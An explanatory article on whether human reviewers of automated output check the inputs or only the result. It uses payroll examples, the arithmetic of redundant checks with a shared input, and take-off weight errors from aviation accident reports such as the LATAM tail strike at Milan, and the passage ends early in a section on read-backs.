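# Do human reviewers of automated outputs check the inputs or only the result?

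## What is the difference between checking an input and checking a result?

Human review of automated output means that a person examines what a machine has produced before anyone acts on it. Pilots review the take-off speeds that a computer calculates for them, nurses review the rate on an infusion pump, and officials review the scores that software assigns to applicants. The review usually ends in a sign-off, in which a named person approves the output and takes responsibility for it. The signature reveals little about what that person checked. They may have traced the figures to their source documents, or only glanced at the answer and found nothing odd in it.

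### From the source to the stated result

An automated task can be split into four parts. The source is the document, instrument or person that holds the facts. The input is the data, documents or instructions the system uses to produce its answer. Processing is what the system does with the input, and the stated result is the answer it shows the reviewer.

Suppose a warehouse worker on £15 an hour writes 36 hours on her timesheet, and a clerk types 39. The payroll program multiplies 39 by 15 and prints a payslip for £585. The multiplication is correct, but the payslip is £45 too high. Someone who looks only at the payslip sees an ordinary week's wage, and repeating the multiplication would not reveal the error.

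An input can be wrong even if nobody mistypes a digit. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) reports from its accident work that people also use the wrong figure, fail to update a figure, or leave one out. In payroll, the clerk might enter another worker's hours, keep last year's rate, or forget the overtime. The source can also be wrong, for example if the worker wrote 36 hours but went home early on Friday and worked 34.

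A result check judges the stated result without going back to the inputs. An input check compares the inputs with their source or with the thing they describe. People use the word "check" for a range of activities, from glancing at a payslip to walking to the warehouse to count the stock.

### Five kinds of check

The kinds below run from the answer back towards the world.

In a **plausibility check**, the reviewer asks whether the result is about the right size. Pilots call this a gross error check. A reviewer would reject a payslip for £5,850 at once, without looking at any other document, whether the fault lay in the program, the typing or the timesheet. The payslip for £585 would pass. The check catches more errors when the reviewer can predict the answer more closely, so a supervisor who knows that this worker never does more than 36 hours would query £585 too. Auditors use a formal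 version called "analytical procedures". PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the evidence standard of the US regulator for company audits, describes these as the study of plausible relationships among data, together with the investigation of significant differences from expected amounts.

In *What are we doing when we double check?*, Pfeiffer, Zimmermann and Schwappach (2020) distinguish a check, which compares information from two or more sources, from a plausibility review, in which professionals judge one piece of information against their own knowledge, as when a nurse realises that a drug needs a different carrier solution. Comparing works best with as little interpretation as possible, so they suggest reading the digits of a pump rate from right to left to avoid simply seeing the expected number. A plausibility review depends on interpretation, so it needs a calm place and everything the reviewer knows.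 They cite an earlier simulation in which adding a question meant to provoke critical thinking to a checklist did not help nurses find errors in clinical decisions.

The payslip and the bank transfer both show £585. Comparing them exposes any mistake in copying the amount from one to the other. But both amounts depend on the 39 that the clerk typed, so the comparison cannot reveal an error in that shared input. Similarly, under PCAOB audit rules, more evidence of the same type cannot compensate for poor quality.

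Agreement checks are common on flight decks, where they are often called cross-checks. A cross-check is one person's check of what another person or a machine has entered or produced. In an airline procedure quoted by the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB, 2017), one pilot calls out a speed from the aircraft's flight management system and the other compares it with the figure on the crew's tablet computer. This can expose a difference between the two devices, but if both have the same wrong weight, the speeds will match.

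**Recalculation from the same input** means that the reviewer takes the 39 hours and the £15 and does the sum again. Auditors also use "recalculation" to mean checking mathematical accuracy. It finds a faulty formula or a misplaced rate, provided the reviewer does the sum by some other means. Code7700's *Takeoff Landing Data*, guidance for pilots on a specialist website, warns that two people using the same software can both get the same faulty output, and gives this as a reason to develop a sense of what is "about right" for the aircraft.

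**Recalculation from a separately obtained input.** The reviewer fetches the timesheet, reads 36, calculates £540, and only then looks at the payslip. This check is independent because the reviewer obtains the inputs separately and doesn't know the expected answer. Code7700 recommends it for take-off data. One pilot programs the first device, and the other gathers the fuel load, passenger load, cargo weight, weather and runway conditions for a second device without asking for the first pilot's figures.

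Not hearing the answer first matters because people tend to see what they expect. *Independent Double Checks*, from the US Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), gives the example of a nurse who holds up a syringe, says it contains 5 units of insulin, and asks a colleague to check it, so the colleague knows the answer before checking. Pfeiffer and colleagues describe an alternative for pill counts, in which the second person counts without knowing the first person's number, writes down the new number, and then compares the two. They add that full independence is possible for counting and calculating but not for comparing, since nobody can compare two labels without reading one of them first.

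Health guidance uses "independent" in a narrower sense than the one above. The NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service's *Understanding when a check adds value to medication processes* describes an independent check as one in which two people separately verify that the information agrees with the documentation or instruction, neither knowing the other's result. Both people can meet this standard while reading the same document, so if the prescription lists the wrong patient weight, they will calculate the same wrong dose.

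The last possibility is to check the source against the world, using gate records or the foreman to find out whether the timesheet is true. An auditor might physically examine an asset or get written confirmation directly from an outside party. PCAOB notes that watching a procedure provides evidence only about the moment of watching, and that people may behave differently when observed. Even if the foreman confirms the hours, the clerk can still mistype them.

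The table shows how each check performs on three faults in the payroll run, assuming the reviewer makes no mistakes and does any calculations without the payroll program.

| Check | Faulty formula in the program | 39 typed for 36 | False timesheet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility of the result | Only if the effect is large | Only if the effect is large | Only if the effect is large |
| Agreement between two results | Only if the second result comes from another program | Only if someone entered the hours separately for each | Not if both rest on the timesheet |
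| Recalculation from the same input | Yes | No | No |
| Recalculation from a separately obtained input | Yes | Yes | No |
| Comparison of the source with the world | No | No | Yes |

Audit standards distinguish checking an input from checking a result. An auditor who relies on information the company produced must test its accuracy and completeness, or test the company's controls over them, and redoing the arithmetic is not enough.

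### When the result is enough

For some tasks, the result contains everything needed to check it. A completed sudoku includes the printed clues, so anyone can verify it by looking for the digits 1 to 9 in every row, column and box. Solving the puzzle takes far longer. Bonato, in *The P vs NP problem*, uses sudoku to introduce the class of problems whose answers are easy to verify. Wei, in *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier’s Law*, also observes that some tasks are much easier to verify than to solve, and applies this to the training of AI systems.

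Some results can't be checked without their inputs. The same number of milligrams may be right for one patient and dangerous for another, so a reviewer checking a dose has to find the patient's weight, the prescription and perhaps a laboratory value. Checking a take-off speed likewise requires knowing the aircraft's weight and the runway. Many other results can be partly checked on their own. A reviewer can see from an invoice whether its lines add up to the total, but needs a delivery note or a look at the shelves to tell whether the goods arrived. A summary of a long document is more like the dose, since it can read smoothly and still leave out the one clause that mattered.

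Checking inputs takes more work than checking results, because the reviewer needs access to the source, time to find the right entry, and often some knowledge of how the data was produced. Scanning a few hundred payslips for odd amounts might take minutes, while comparing each with its timesheet could take a day. Checking only the result is therefore sometimes the right choice, such as when the result can be verified on its own, when any error that matters would be large enough to notice, when somebody has already verified the inputs, or when a mistake is easy to correct. SKYbrary's *Use of Erroneous Parameters at Takeoff*, from an online library of aviation safety, summarises research in which errors in take-off data were frequent but crews generally caught them, through standard procedures or personal methods such as mental arithmetic. The NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service accepts that a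 single check, by the person who did the task, may sometimes be sufficient.

A reviewer can also check only some of the inputs. Under the audit standard, an auditor may examine all items, pick out specific ones, or draw a sample. Examining everything suits a small number of large items, or a test that a computer can run over the whole set. Picking out suspicious items is efficient, but the auditor cannot project the results to the rest.

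Reviewers can also waste effort by checking the wrong thing. ISMP gives a hypothetical example of a hospital that requires a nurse to recalculate a cancer patient's body surface area, which determines the dose. When the hospital reviews this rule, it may find that the prescriber, the electronic record, a nurse practitioner and several pharmacists have all calculated or confirmed the figure already, but nobody verifies whether the patient is due that drug on that day of the treatment cycle. ISMP advises having the nurse check this instead.

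People also skip input checks for reasons that have little to do with weighing the effort involved. *Automation Bias*, a study of airline pilots by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, gave the usual definition of this pattern, which is relying on an automated cue instead of seeking and weighing the information oneself. It leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is following automated advice that is wrong, and an omission error is failing to act because the automation gave no alert. The habit is hard to notice from the outside because it does no visible harm while the machine is right. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the provision on human oversight in the EU's AI Act, requires that overseers be able to remain aware of the tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying on the output" of a system.

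Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, a review of 35 studies, cite an earlier review's finding that people are more likely to trust an automated answer too much when it is harder to verify. If that holds generally, they would over-trust a dose or a speed, whose inputs are somewhere else, more than an answer that comes with its proof. Measuring how often people open the underlying data takes experiments.

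### The arithmetic of a shared input

Organisations often respond to errors by adding a second reviewer. How much that helps depends on what the two reviewers have in common and can be calculated with a short formula.

Let p be the chance that a result contains an error. Let c be the share of those errors that lie in an input which both reviewers share and cannot see to be wrong, such as the mistyped 39. Let m be each reviewer's chance of missing an error that is visible. Errors in the shared input all get through, which contributes p × c. Of the visible errors, p × (1 − c), the first reviewer misses a fraction m, and the second misses a fraction m of what is left. What remains after both is therefore

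p × (c + (1 − c) × m²).

Suppose p is 1 in 1,000 and m is 0.1, so that each reviewer catches nine in ten visible errors. With c = 0, two reviewers leave 1 error per 100,000 results. With c = 0.3, they leave about 31. Replacing m² with m gives the figures for one reviewer, and replacing it with m³ gives those for three.

| Share of errors in the common input (c) | One reviewer | Two reviewers | Three reviewers |
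|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | 19 | 10.9 | 10.1 |
| 0.3 | 37 | 30.7 | 30.1 |

*Errors remaining per 100,000 results, for p = 1 in 1,000 and m = 0.1.*

If reviewers have no blind spots in common, each extra reviewer removes nine tenths of the remaining errors. At c = 0.3, a third reviewer removes almost none. Having one of two reviewers check the source removes far more. That reviewer can now see the input errors and misses a tenth of them, so the remaining error rate becomes p × (c × m + (1 − c) × m²), which is 3.7 in 100,000, down from 31.

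Reliability engineers know the effect from machinery. Jones (2025), in *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, a NASA conference paper, explains that redundancy cannot reduce the total chance of failure below the chance of a common-cause failure. He estimates that common causes typically account for a tenth of all failures, and finds that going beyond two or three identical units usually adds little. That share is for equipment, and there is no reason to expect it to hold for payslips or prescriptions. He recommends using different technologies and makers and avoiding shared control, power and location, and this advice carries over more easily.

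Claims for double-checking can leave this term out. ISMP reasons that a check which detects 95 per cent of errors cuts an error rate of 10 per cent to 0.5 per cent, which is the formula for one checker with c = 0 and m = 0.05. If three errors in ten lay in an input that the checker also relied on, the error rate would fall only to 3.35 per cent. ISMP does warn that double checks are weaker against errors that arise from the surroundings, such as a badly designed label, because the second person sees the same label. The 95 per cent figure is also high, and ISMP's own list of studies includes detection rates as low as 15 per cent.

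The values of p, c and m above are illustrative, not measured. The formula assumes that both reviewers are equally good, correct every error they find, introduce no new ones, and never detect a shared error. The last assumption is too pessimistic where a plausibility check would catch the larger errors, and c should then count only the errors that look right.

By contrast, assuming that the reviewers' misses are independent makes the formula underestimate the errors that remain. ISMP traces failed checks to habit, excessive trust in the colleague and the belief that somebody else will catch the mistake, all of which make the second reviewer more likely to miss what the first one missed. If the second reviewer missed half of the errors that got past the first, rather than the tenth that the formula assumes, two reviewers with no shared input would leave 5 errors in 100,000 instead of 1.

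## How do flight crews check the data behind their take-off speeds?

Before take-off, two airline pilots each calculate the take-off speeds on a separate device, compare their results, and enter the agreed figures in the aircraft's computer. This is an everyday case of two reviewers checking one machine-made answer. Airlines set these steps out in manuals, and investigators publish detailed accounts of flights on which the steps failed, so researchers can trace a single number from its source to the runway.

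### Speeds, thrust and weight

A jet's take-off speeds depend on its weight. V1, the decision speed, is the highest speed at which the pilot can still begin to abandon the take-off. At VR, the rotation speed, the pilot raises the nose. V2, the take-off safety speed, is the minimum speed for the first part of the climb if an engine fails. Crews also choose a thrust setting, usually below full thrust to spare the engines. They set the reduction by entering an "assumed temperature" higher than the real one, since engines produce less thrust in hot air.

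If the weight used in the calculation is too low, the take-off speeds and thrust will be too low as well. The aircraft then accelerates slowly, and the pilot raises the nose before the wings can produce enough lift. The tail may strike the runway, or the aircraft may run out of runway.

Crews work with several weight figures. The zero fuel weight is the weight of the aircraft with its crew, passengers, bags and cargo but no usable fuel. The take-off weight adds the fuel on board at the start of the take-off. The gross weight is the weight at any moment, so before departure it also includes the fuel the aircraft will burn while taxiing. On a long flight the zero fuel weight and the take-off weight can differ by more than 100 tonnes.

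### From the loadsheet to the aircraft's computer

Procedures vary between airlines and aircraft types. On the Boeing 777 the steps are roughly as follows, based on the manuals reproduced in ANSV's *Accident Boeing B777-300ER, registration marks PT-MUG* (the Italian investigators' final report, February 2026) and BEA's *Serious incident on 22 May 2015 at Paris* (the French investigators' report on an earlier event, 2019).

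Load control, the airline office that works out the weight and balance of each flight, issues a **loadsheet** listing the zero fuel weight, take-off weight, number of people, fuel and centre of gravity. The pilots do not count the passengers or weigh the bags themselves. The captain accepts the loadsheet, and can check that its weights are plausible by comparing them with the estimates in the flight plan. A difference of a tonne or two is normal, so this comparison can reveal only larger errors.

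One pilot then types the zero fuel weight into the flight management computer (FMC), which handles navigation and performance, and the other pilot checks this input against the loadsheet. The FMC adds the fuel measured by the tank gauges and displays the gross weight, which the crew compares with the paperwork. This comparison is only partly independent, because the fuel figure comes from the aircraft but the rest of the total comes from the loadsheet. The two weights also don't match exactly, because the final loadsheet gives the take-off weight, and the gross weight on the FMC is a few hundred kilograms higher.

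The crew then uses an **electronic flight bag** (EFB), a tablet or laptop with software that calculates take-off performance. The LATAM crew in the Italian report used tablets that were not connected to the aircraft's computers, so a pilot had to type in the take-off weight again, along with the runway, wind, temperature and other conditions. The software returned a flap setting, a thrust setting and the three speeds. If each pilot reads the weight from the loadsheet, a mistake by one will show up as a difference between the tablets.

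The pilots then compare tablets. Air France's procedure called for them to compare the data they had entered and then the results. Both comparisons show whether the tablets agree. The entered data is checked against its source only if someone also compares the tablets with the loadsheet.

When the tablets agree, one pilot reads out the settings and speeds and the other types them into the FMC. Checking this entry, or reading the speeds aloud later during the checklist, shows only whether the figures were copied correctly. But the FMC also calculates its own reference speeds from the weight it already holds. If the crew displays these beside the tablet's speeds, they can compare two results based on weights that came by different routes. A 777 instructor told the Italian investigators that the two sets normally differ by no more than two knots. However, Boeing told BEA that most airlines do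 not use the reference speeds, and it gives no figure for how large a difference is acceptable.

The most direct check is to compare the weight on the loadsheet, the tablet and the FMC. This input check would expose a wrong weight in the tablets even if the speeds looked normal. ATSB's *Take-off performance calculation and entry errors* (2011), a review of accidents and incidents, gives the more general advice to check both the inputs and the outputs of the calculation. In some of the cases it covers, the airline required crews to cross-check the speeds but not the weight.

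### The LATAM tail strike at Milan

LATAM flight 8073 left Milan Malpensa for São Paulo on 9 July 2024 with 398 people on board. An instructor captain sat in the right seat and flew the take-off. The captain in the left seat was in training and had more than 16,000 flying hours, but only 95 on the 777. A third captain, there to relieve the other two, handled documents and the cabin.

The loadsheet reached the crew about ten minutes before the aircraft left its stand. It gave a zero fuel weight of 219.5 tonnes and a take-off weight of 328.4 tonnes. The instructor read the zero fuel weight aloud, and it was entered correctly into the flight management computer (FMC).

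One of the pilots worked out the take-off weight in his head instead of reading it from the loadsheet. He took the gross weight shown on the flight management computer's display and subtracted about 400 kg for taxi fuel. At around the same time, air traffic control radioed the flight's place in the departure queue, and he answered. The voice recorder then caught him saying "228.8" and repeating it a few seconds later. Both pilots typed 228.8 tonnes into their tablets.

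When the trainee began to read out the results, the instructor stopped him to correct another setting, then told him to read every field on the screen from top to bottom. The instructor confirmed the list, which included the take-off weight. The crew therefore went through the inputs aloud, but the instructor was comparing the weight with a number he had supplied himself a minute before. The results on the two tablets matched, and he had them entered in the FMC.

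| | Calculated for 228.8 t | Calculated for 328.4 t |
|---|---|---|
| V1 (decision speed) | 145 knots | 173 knots |
| VR (rotation speed) | 149 knots | 181 knots |
| V2 (take-off safety speed) | 156 knots | 186 knots |
| Assumed temperature | 56°C | 38°C |
| Thrust setting | 92.6% | 101.4% |

*Take-off data for the Milan flight with flaps at 5°, from the ANSV report.*

The two pilots could have rejected 228.8 tonnes without opening any document. It was only about 9 tonnes more than the zero fuel weight the instructor had read out less than a minute earlier, and the aircraft had 109 tonnes of fuel in its tanks. But it is an ordinary weight for a 777 with little fuel, so the software did not reject it. The trainee said afterwards that the speeds had seemed vaguely strange to him. He had run a preliminary calculation that gave much higher speeds and a different flap setting, but the new calculation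 had overwritten it. The loadsheet was also less visible than it had been a few months earlier, when crews still printed it and kept it between the seats with the main figures highlighted.

One more check could have exposed the error. As the trainee entered the speeds, the instructor read out a message on the FMC display, "V-SPEEDS UNAVAILABLE", and said he did not understand it. The FMC's reference speeds were missing. The third captain suggested checking that the function to display them was on, which it was. About half a minute after reading out the message, the instructor said to proceed.

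The FMC had the correct weight, because the crew had entered the right zero fuel weight and the fuel weight came from the gauges. The thrust and flap settings, however, came from the tablets, which had used a weight 100 tonnes too low. The FMC could not find a valid take-off for the real weight at that thrust, so it displayed no speeds. The crew therefore lost the comparison that could best have revealed the error, as it would have shown a gap of more than 20 knots. Without knowing it, they also lost a safeguard, because the FMC normally replaces any speed below its calculated minimum but now had no minimum to apply.

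LATAM's manual prohibited take-off with this message on the display. But that passage covered a light aircraft at high thrust, the reverse of the situation at Milan, and did not list rechecking the data as a remedy. Neither the trainee nor the third captain had seen the message before, and the crew thought it came from a small difference between the FMC's speeds and their own.

The instructor began to raise the nose at 150 knots. The aircraft did not lift, and the tail scraped the runway for 723 metres, cutting a groove up to 6 centimetres deep. The third captain called twice for full thrust. The aircraft left the ground about 800 metres before the end of the runway and crossed the far end at 155 feet. The crew dumped 72 tonnes of fuel and landed back at Malpensa with nobody hurt.

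ANSV lists the pilots' failure to calculate individually as a contributing factor, and concludes that saying the weight aloud turned a duplicated procedure into a "single point of failure". The rules were unclear, which qualifies this finding somewhat. One LATAM manual told both pilots to calculate individually, while another told one pilot to calculate and the other to verify. Neither manual banned saying the weight aloud or explained where pilots should get it. LATAM told the investigators that its pilots take the weight from the loadsheet and compare the tablet with the FMC, but ANSV could not find that comparison in the manuals.

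In August 2024 LATAM prohibited pilots from asking each other for the figures used in the calculation. Each pilot must now take them directly from the official document. The airline also added a third tablet to its 777 cockpits so the third pilot can repeat the calculation. These changes restore the separate readings, although all the pilots still depend on the same loadsheet.

### The same error at Paris in 2015

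Nine years before the Milan accident, an Air France 777 freighter took off from Paris for Mexico City with the same 100-tonne error. The co-pilot added up the planned weights in his head and got 243 tonnes instead of 343. The captain worked out the correct figure from the flight plan but also typed 243 into his tablet, so the two tablets agreed. The cockpit voice recording did not survive, so it cannot show why he entered the wrong figure.

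This crew saw an explicit warning when the co-pilot began entering the data and the captain noticed with surprise that the tablet's speeds were about 20 knots below the FMC's reference speeds. The crew decided to wait until refuelling was complete. By then the aircraft was too heavy for the FMC to calculate speeds with the flap setting already entered, and the reference speeds had disappeared. The pilots re-entered all the FMC data, but the speeds did not return. The co-pilot had also told the others in his briefing that "we are heavy", even though a tablet in the cockpit was set for a light aircraft.

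The crew had another chance to catch the error when they received the final loadsheet. The co-pilot recalculated the weight on paper, made a second error of exactly 100 tonnes, and got 241.5 tonnes. He compared this with the 243 tonnes in his tablet and said the figures were consistent. The captain compared the loadsheet's take-off weight with the FMC's gross weight, and these were also consistent because both were right. Every comparison the crew made was between two wrong weights or two right ones, and nobody compared the loadsheet with a tablet.

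The tail did not touch the ground this time, partly because an automatic system reduced the nose-up movement. The freighter crossed the end of the runway at about 170 feet, and the crew found the mistake during the climb when the co-pilot looked at his tablet again.

More than five years before the Milan accident, BEA reported that just saying a weight aloud can undermine a double calculation meant to be independent, and that no procedure required a simultaneous check of the loadsheet, tablet and FMC. Air France had already made about fifteen changes after a similar 100-tonne error on an Airbus A340 in 2004. The two 777 cases show how a crew can lose the benefit of separate calculations, but they are little help in estimating how often this happens, since investigators see only the flights on which it went wrong.

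### Where the errors enter

The most detailed count of take-off data errors is old, covering large-aircraft flights between January 1989 and June 2009. The ATSB searched its own database, records from the International Civil Aviation Organization, accident summaries and foreign investigation reports. It found 31 cases, 20 international and 11 Australian, and classified each by the action that caused the error.

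| What went wrong | Australian cases | International cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crew used the wrong figure | 2 | 11 | 13 |
| Crew entered the figure incorrectly | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Crew did not update the figure | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Crew used the wrong manual | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Crew did not recheck after a change | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Calculation left out some data | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Source of the error unknown | 0 | 1 | 1 |

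Crews used the wrong figure more often than they mistyped the right one. The wrong figure was typically a real weight other than that flight's take-off weight, such as the zero fuel weight or the previous flight's take-off weight. Comparing the screen with what a colleague has just read out will not find this error, because the colleague has read out the wrong figure and the screen matches it.

In 2006, the crew of a Boeing 747 at Paris-Orly checked their take-off speeds but missed an error in the weight used to calculate them. They had already entered the right weight into a laptop when the first officer accidentally switched it off, erasing the data. When they entered the figures again, the captain, who was also dealing with a mechanic and a hydraulic fault, called out the zero fuel weight instead of the take-off weight. The laptop therefore calculated speeds for about 242 tonnes instead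 of 341. The captain typed these speeds over the correct ones that the aircraft's own computer had calculated. The first officer then checked that the speeds on the laptop and the aircraft matched, which they did because the captain had copied them from one to the other.

The weight was wrong in 16 of the 20 international cases and in 3 of the 11 Australian ones, where wrong speeds were more common. In several cases, the first digit of the weight was off by one. A DC-8 crew at New York in 1991 used 242,000 pounds instead of 342,000, and an Airbus A340 crew at Melbourne in 2009 used 262.9 tonnes instead of 362.9. The other digits were right, so the number could look familiar to a pilot who did not have a rough idea of the correct weight in mind.

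Some errors originated outside the cockpit. At Montego Bay in 2008, the crew of an Airbus A330 could not find the performance manual and telephoned the airline's dispatcher, who ran the calculation with a weight of 120.8 tonnes instead of 210.2. The captain wrote down the results and handed the phone to the first officer, who repeated the process with the same dispatcher and received the same figures. The airline's procedure required a second dispatcher or the duty pilot to make the second calculation.

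ATSB's numbers cover errors that got past the crew or that somebody reported, and ATSB warns that they do not show how often such errors occur. The information on the Australian incidents comes largely from the pilots themselves. Because ATSB looked for calculation and entry errors, its review would tend to miss a flight on which the crew correctly copied a wrong loadsheet. Most of the cases date from when crews used paper charts and laptops, before tablets like LATAM's, but the Milan and Paris events suggest that the switch to tablets has not removed the problem.

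The Applied Anthropology Laboratory's *Use of erroneous parameters at takeoff* (2008), a French study, examined conditions closer to ordinary operations. After two tail strikes in France, investigators, the aviation authority and two airlines formed a working group with the laboratory, which specialises in human factors. The group analysed incident reports, inspected cockpit systems, surveyed pilots at one of the airlines and sent two observers on each of 16 flights. It concluded that errors in take-off parameters were frequent regardless of airline, aircraft or equipment, though crews usually caught them. Sixteen flights is a small sample, and pilots may check more carefully when two observers are watching.

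The French team also suggested why experienced pilots can miss an enormous error. Drawing on earlier work on landing speeds, it noted that the crew can read the speeds from a card, the FMC and the speed display. A pilot can therefore carry out a take-off without memorising them, and does not necessarily compare them with speeds from past flights. The pilot who calls "rotate" responds to a marker on a display and need not know whether 149 knots is a sensible speed for that aircraft.

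ANSV considered both studies along with a 2012 NASA study, *Performance Data Errors in Air Carrier Operations*. It summarised the three as showing that crews often reorganise or simplify the written procedure when the loadsheet arrives late or the runway changes, and that cross-checks then tend to lose their independence or seem redundant. The instructor's mental subtraction and the loadsheet that arrived ten minutes before departure at Milan both fit that description.

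### When the loadsheet is wrong

A crew can follow every step correctly and still have the wrong weight. On 1 December 2024, a Qantas Boeing 737 flying from Perth to Sydney diverted to Canberra because of bad weather. A staff member preparing the onward flight entered a smaller type of aircraft in the airline's system, which automatically removed passengers from the flight. The staff member later corrected the type, but this did not restore the passengers. According to ATSB's *Loadsheet error not communicated prior to 737 take-off* (2025), the loadsheet omitted 51 people who were on board and gave a weight that was 4,291 kg too low.

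Several people had a chance to correct the passenger count. Airport staff closed the flight using the faulty data. When a colleague pointed out the missing passengers, the staff tried to restore them, failed, and assumed that load control would resolve it. Load control doubted the data but issued the loadsheet because it took the airport's closing of the flight as confirmation that the figures were right. Each office relied on the other, and neither checked the count.

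The load control manager discovered the error before the aircraft left, but the warning did not reach the pilots. They did not answer a mobile phone call, and they had turned off the company radio to avoid distractions while entering the loadsheet data. Staff then radioed the gate agent, who believed the cabin manager standing nearby had overheard the message and would pass it on. The cabin manager later did not remember hearing it. The crew learned of the mistake after take-off.

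None of the cockpit comparisons could have found this. Both pilots could read the loadsheet separately, calculate without speaking, and compare the weights on the loadsheet, the tablet and the FMC, and everything would agree because it all came from the loadsheet. The speeds were only 3 to 4 knots too low, too small a difference to seem odd to an experienced pilot. Safety margins protected the flight, because the crew used the full length of the runway and left the headwind, which shortens the take-off run, out of the calculation.

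Qantas has since required a headcount whenever staff notice a passenger discrepancy, to check the recorded number against the actual one. It also decided to let load control send corrections directly to the cockpit by data link. A similar small omission occurred in 2007, when the crew of an MD-83 in Sweden took off without adding 29 bags to the load and trim sheet. The captain had understood the loading agent to say that there were only a few. The crew had also left the tailwind out of their calculation, and the aircraft struck the approach lights beyond the runway.

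### When the figures go out of date

An input can also be correct when the pilot enters it and wrong by the time of take-off. The crew may notice little, as two departures from London Luton in 2025 show. On one of them, on 13 June, the crew of an Airbus A320 calculated the take-off for the full length of the runway but joined it at an intersection, which left a shorter distance. AAIB (2026) reports that the crew did not notice the error during the take-off. The airline found it later that day through flight data monitoring, which analyses recordings from routine flights.

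The other departure came much closer to an accident. On 22 April a Boeing 737-8 took off with an incorrect power setting from a different point from the one its crew had planned. According to AAIB (2026), the pilots raised the nose with fewer than 162 metres of paved runway left, and the aircraft was 13 feet above the ground at the runway threshold. Comparing weights would not have helped in either case, because the weight was not the problem. The data on the two tablets would also have matched, since both held the original departure point.

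The timing of the checks explains part of this. Crews do most of their comparing before the engines start. The runway, wind and departure point can still change during taxiing, when the pilots are also steering, talking to controllers and running checklists. In the ATSB's review, operating or weather conditions had changed in 15 of the 31 cases. At New Orleans in 1989, for instance, the crew of a Boeing 727 had prepared for a 9,228-foot runway but took off from a 7,000-foot one, and the aircraft hit a lighting control box beyond the end.

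Airlines' rules for when to recalculate take-off speeds tend to cover changes in weight. Air France's 777 crews had to repeat the calculation if the final weight was higher than the preliminary one, or lower by more than five tonnes. A change of departure point should also trigger a recalculation, and the best time to check for one is just before take-off, when the crew can compare the aircraft's actual position with the one used in the calculation.

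### Plausibility limits, weight comparison and take-off monitoring

Investigators have long argued that crews need automatic help. The simplest kind is a plausibility limit, which alerts the crew to an unlikely weight. In 1999 the crew of a Boeing 767 at Copenhagen entered the zero fuel weight as the take-off weight, and the system raised no alert because it checked only for weights above the aircraft's maximum. The airline changed it to warn crews when a weight differed by more than 8 tonnes from the average for the route. A limit like that would have caught the 100-tonne errors at Milan and Paris. It would probably have missed the 4.3-tonne error at Canberra, and tightening it would produce more false alarms on unusually light or heavy flights.

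Software can also check the speeds. After an accident at Auckland in 2003, New Zealand's investigators recommended that Boeing make the FMC alert crews to any speed or weight that did not match its own figures. According to the ATSB, Boeing objected that the comparison would not work if the crew had entered the wrong weight into the FMC, and could lead them to replace correct speeds with wrong ones. Manual calculations also take more factors into account than the FMC does, so some differences are legitimate, and frequent false warnings would teach crews to ignore them. These are reasonable objections to using the FMC's speeds as the standard, but they are weaker against comparing weights, which should match to within the taxi fuel whatever method the airline uses to calculate speeds.

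A weight comparison in the flight bag automatically checks the weight in the tablet against the weight in the FMC. It would have exposed the error on both 777s, where the FMC had the right weight throughout. It works only if the two devices can exchange data, which LATAM's tablets could not do, and if the FMC has the correct zero fuel weight. A faulty loadsheet would put the same error in both devices, and catching it would require an on-board weighing system that measures the aircraft's actual weight.

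Airbus has developed take-off securing, which checks the data that the crew enters before departure, and take-off monitoring, which tracks the aircraft's performance during the take-off run. Airbus offers optional upgrades for some aircraft already in service. Monitoring during the run helps against errors from any source, but it can only react once the aircraft is moving and has used some of the runway.

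The table shows what each check could be expected to find in the three types of case, assuming that it works as intended.

| Check | Wrong weight in both tablets (Milan) | Passengers missing from the loadsheet (Canberra) | Changed departure point (Luton) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing the two tablets | No | No | No |
| Comparing the weights on loadsheet, tablet and FMC | Yes | No | No |
| Alert for a weight over 8 tonnes from the route average | Yes | Unlikely | No |
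| On-board weighing, compared with the tablet | Yes | Yes, if accurate enough | No |
| Comparing actual and planned runway position | No | No | Yes |

Pilots can also catch errors by noticing when a setting looks wrong, but automation can weaken this defence. In 2014 Air France introduced software that selected the best flap setting for each flight. Until then its 777 freighters had normally used 15 degrees, so 5 degrees would have stood out. The airline forecast that the software would choose 5 degrees for about 92 per cent of freighter take-offs. On the 2015 flight the 5-degree setting still surprised one of the relief pilots, but he did not voice his doubts.

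Airlines can also look for errors after the flight. Air France tested a method that searches flight recordings for take-off speeds too low for the aircraft's actual weight. It found about thirty cases on the A320 and one each on the 777 and the A330/A340 fleet. In most of the A320 cases, pilots had entered the take-off weight in place of the zero fuel weight. Investigators would otherwise have heard of few of these flights, which suggests that published accidents account for a small part of these errors. LATAM had no such monitoring for take-off data at the time of the Milan accident.

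The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has so far relied mostly on advice. Its safety bulletin, revised in 2021, recommends that airlines assess the risk of wrong take-off data, train crews about it and check flight recordings for cases. In 2025 EASA proposed requiring take-off monitoring systems on new large aircraft. The systems would alert crews to errors in the take-off data and to a wrong position on the runway, and on the largest category of aircraft they would also monitor performance during the take-off run. Newly built aircraft of existing types would need them from about 2033.

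EASA rejected compulsory upgrades for aircraft already in service, citing cost, technical difficulty and the variety of existing systems, and several manufacturers agreed. ANSV calls the proposal significant but points out that it leaves out the aircraft most exposed to the problem. These include the 777 that struck its tail at Milan, which was built in 2012.

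## What does a read-back prove?

A message can be heard correctly and still be wrong, like the weight that one LATAM pilot said aloud at Milan. Pilots and air traffic controllers use the read-back to catch misheard figures. The person who receives a message repeats it so that the sender can correct any mistake. Hospital laboratories and nuclear control rooms use versions of this procedure.

### One clearance through the loop

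A clearance is a controller's instruction or permission to a particular flight. *An Analysis of En Route Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Cardosi, 1993) transcribes one in which a US controller told an airliner to fly a heading of 180 degrees until it rejoined its route, and to descend to 12,000 feet. The controller stumbled over the heading. The pilot read back a heading of 120 and asked whether the altitude was 16,000 or 12,000 feet. The controller repeated both figures, and the pilot then read them back correctly.

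Controllers call their part the hear-back. They listen for any difference between the clearance and the read-back, and if they do not object, the pilot treats the clearance as confirmed. This checks whether the message received matches the message sent. It showed that the figure 180 had been transmitted correctly by radio.

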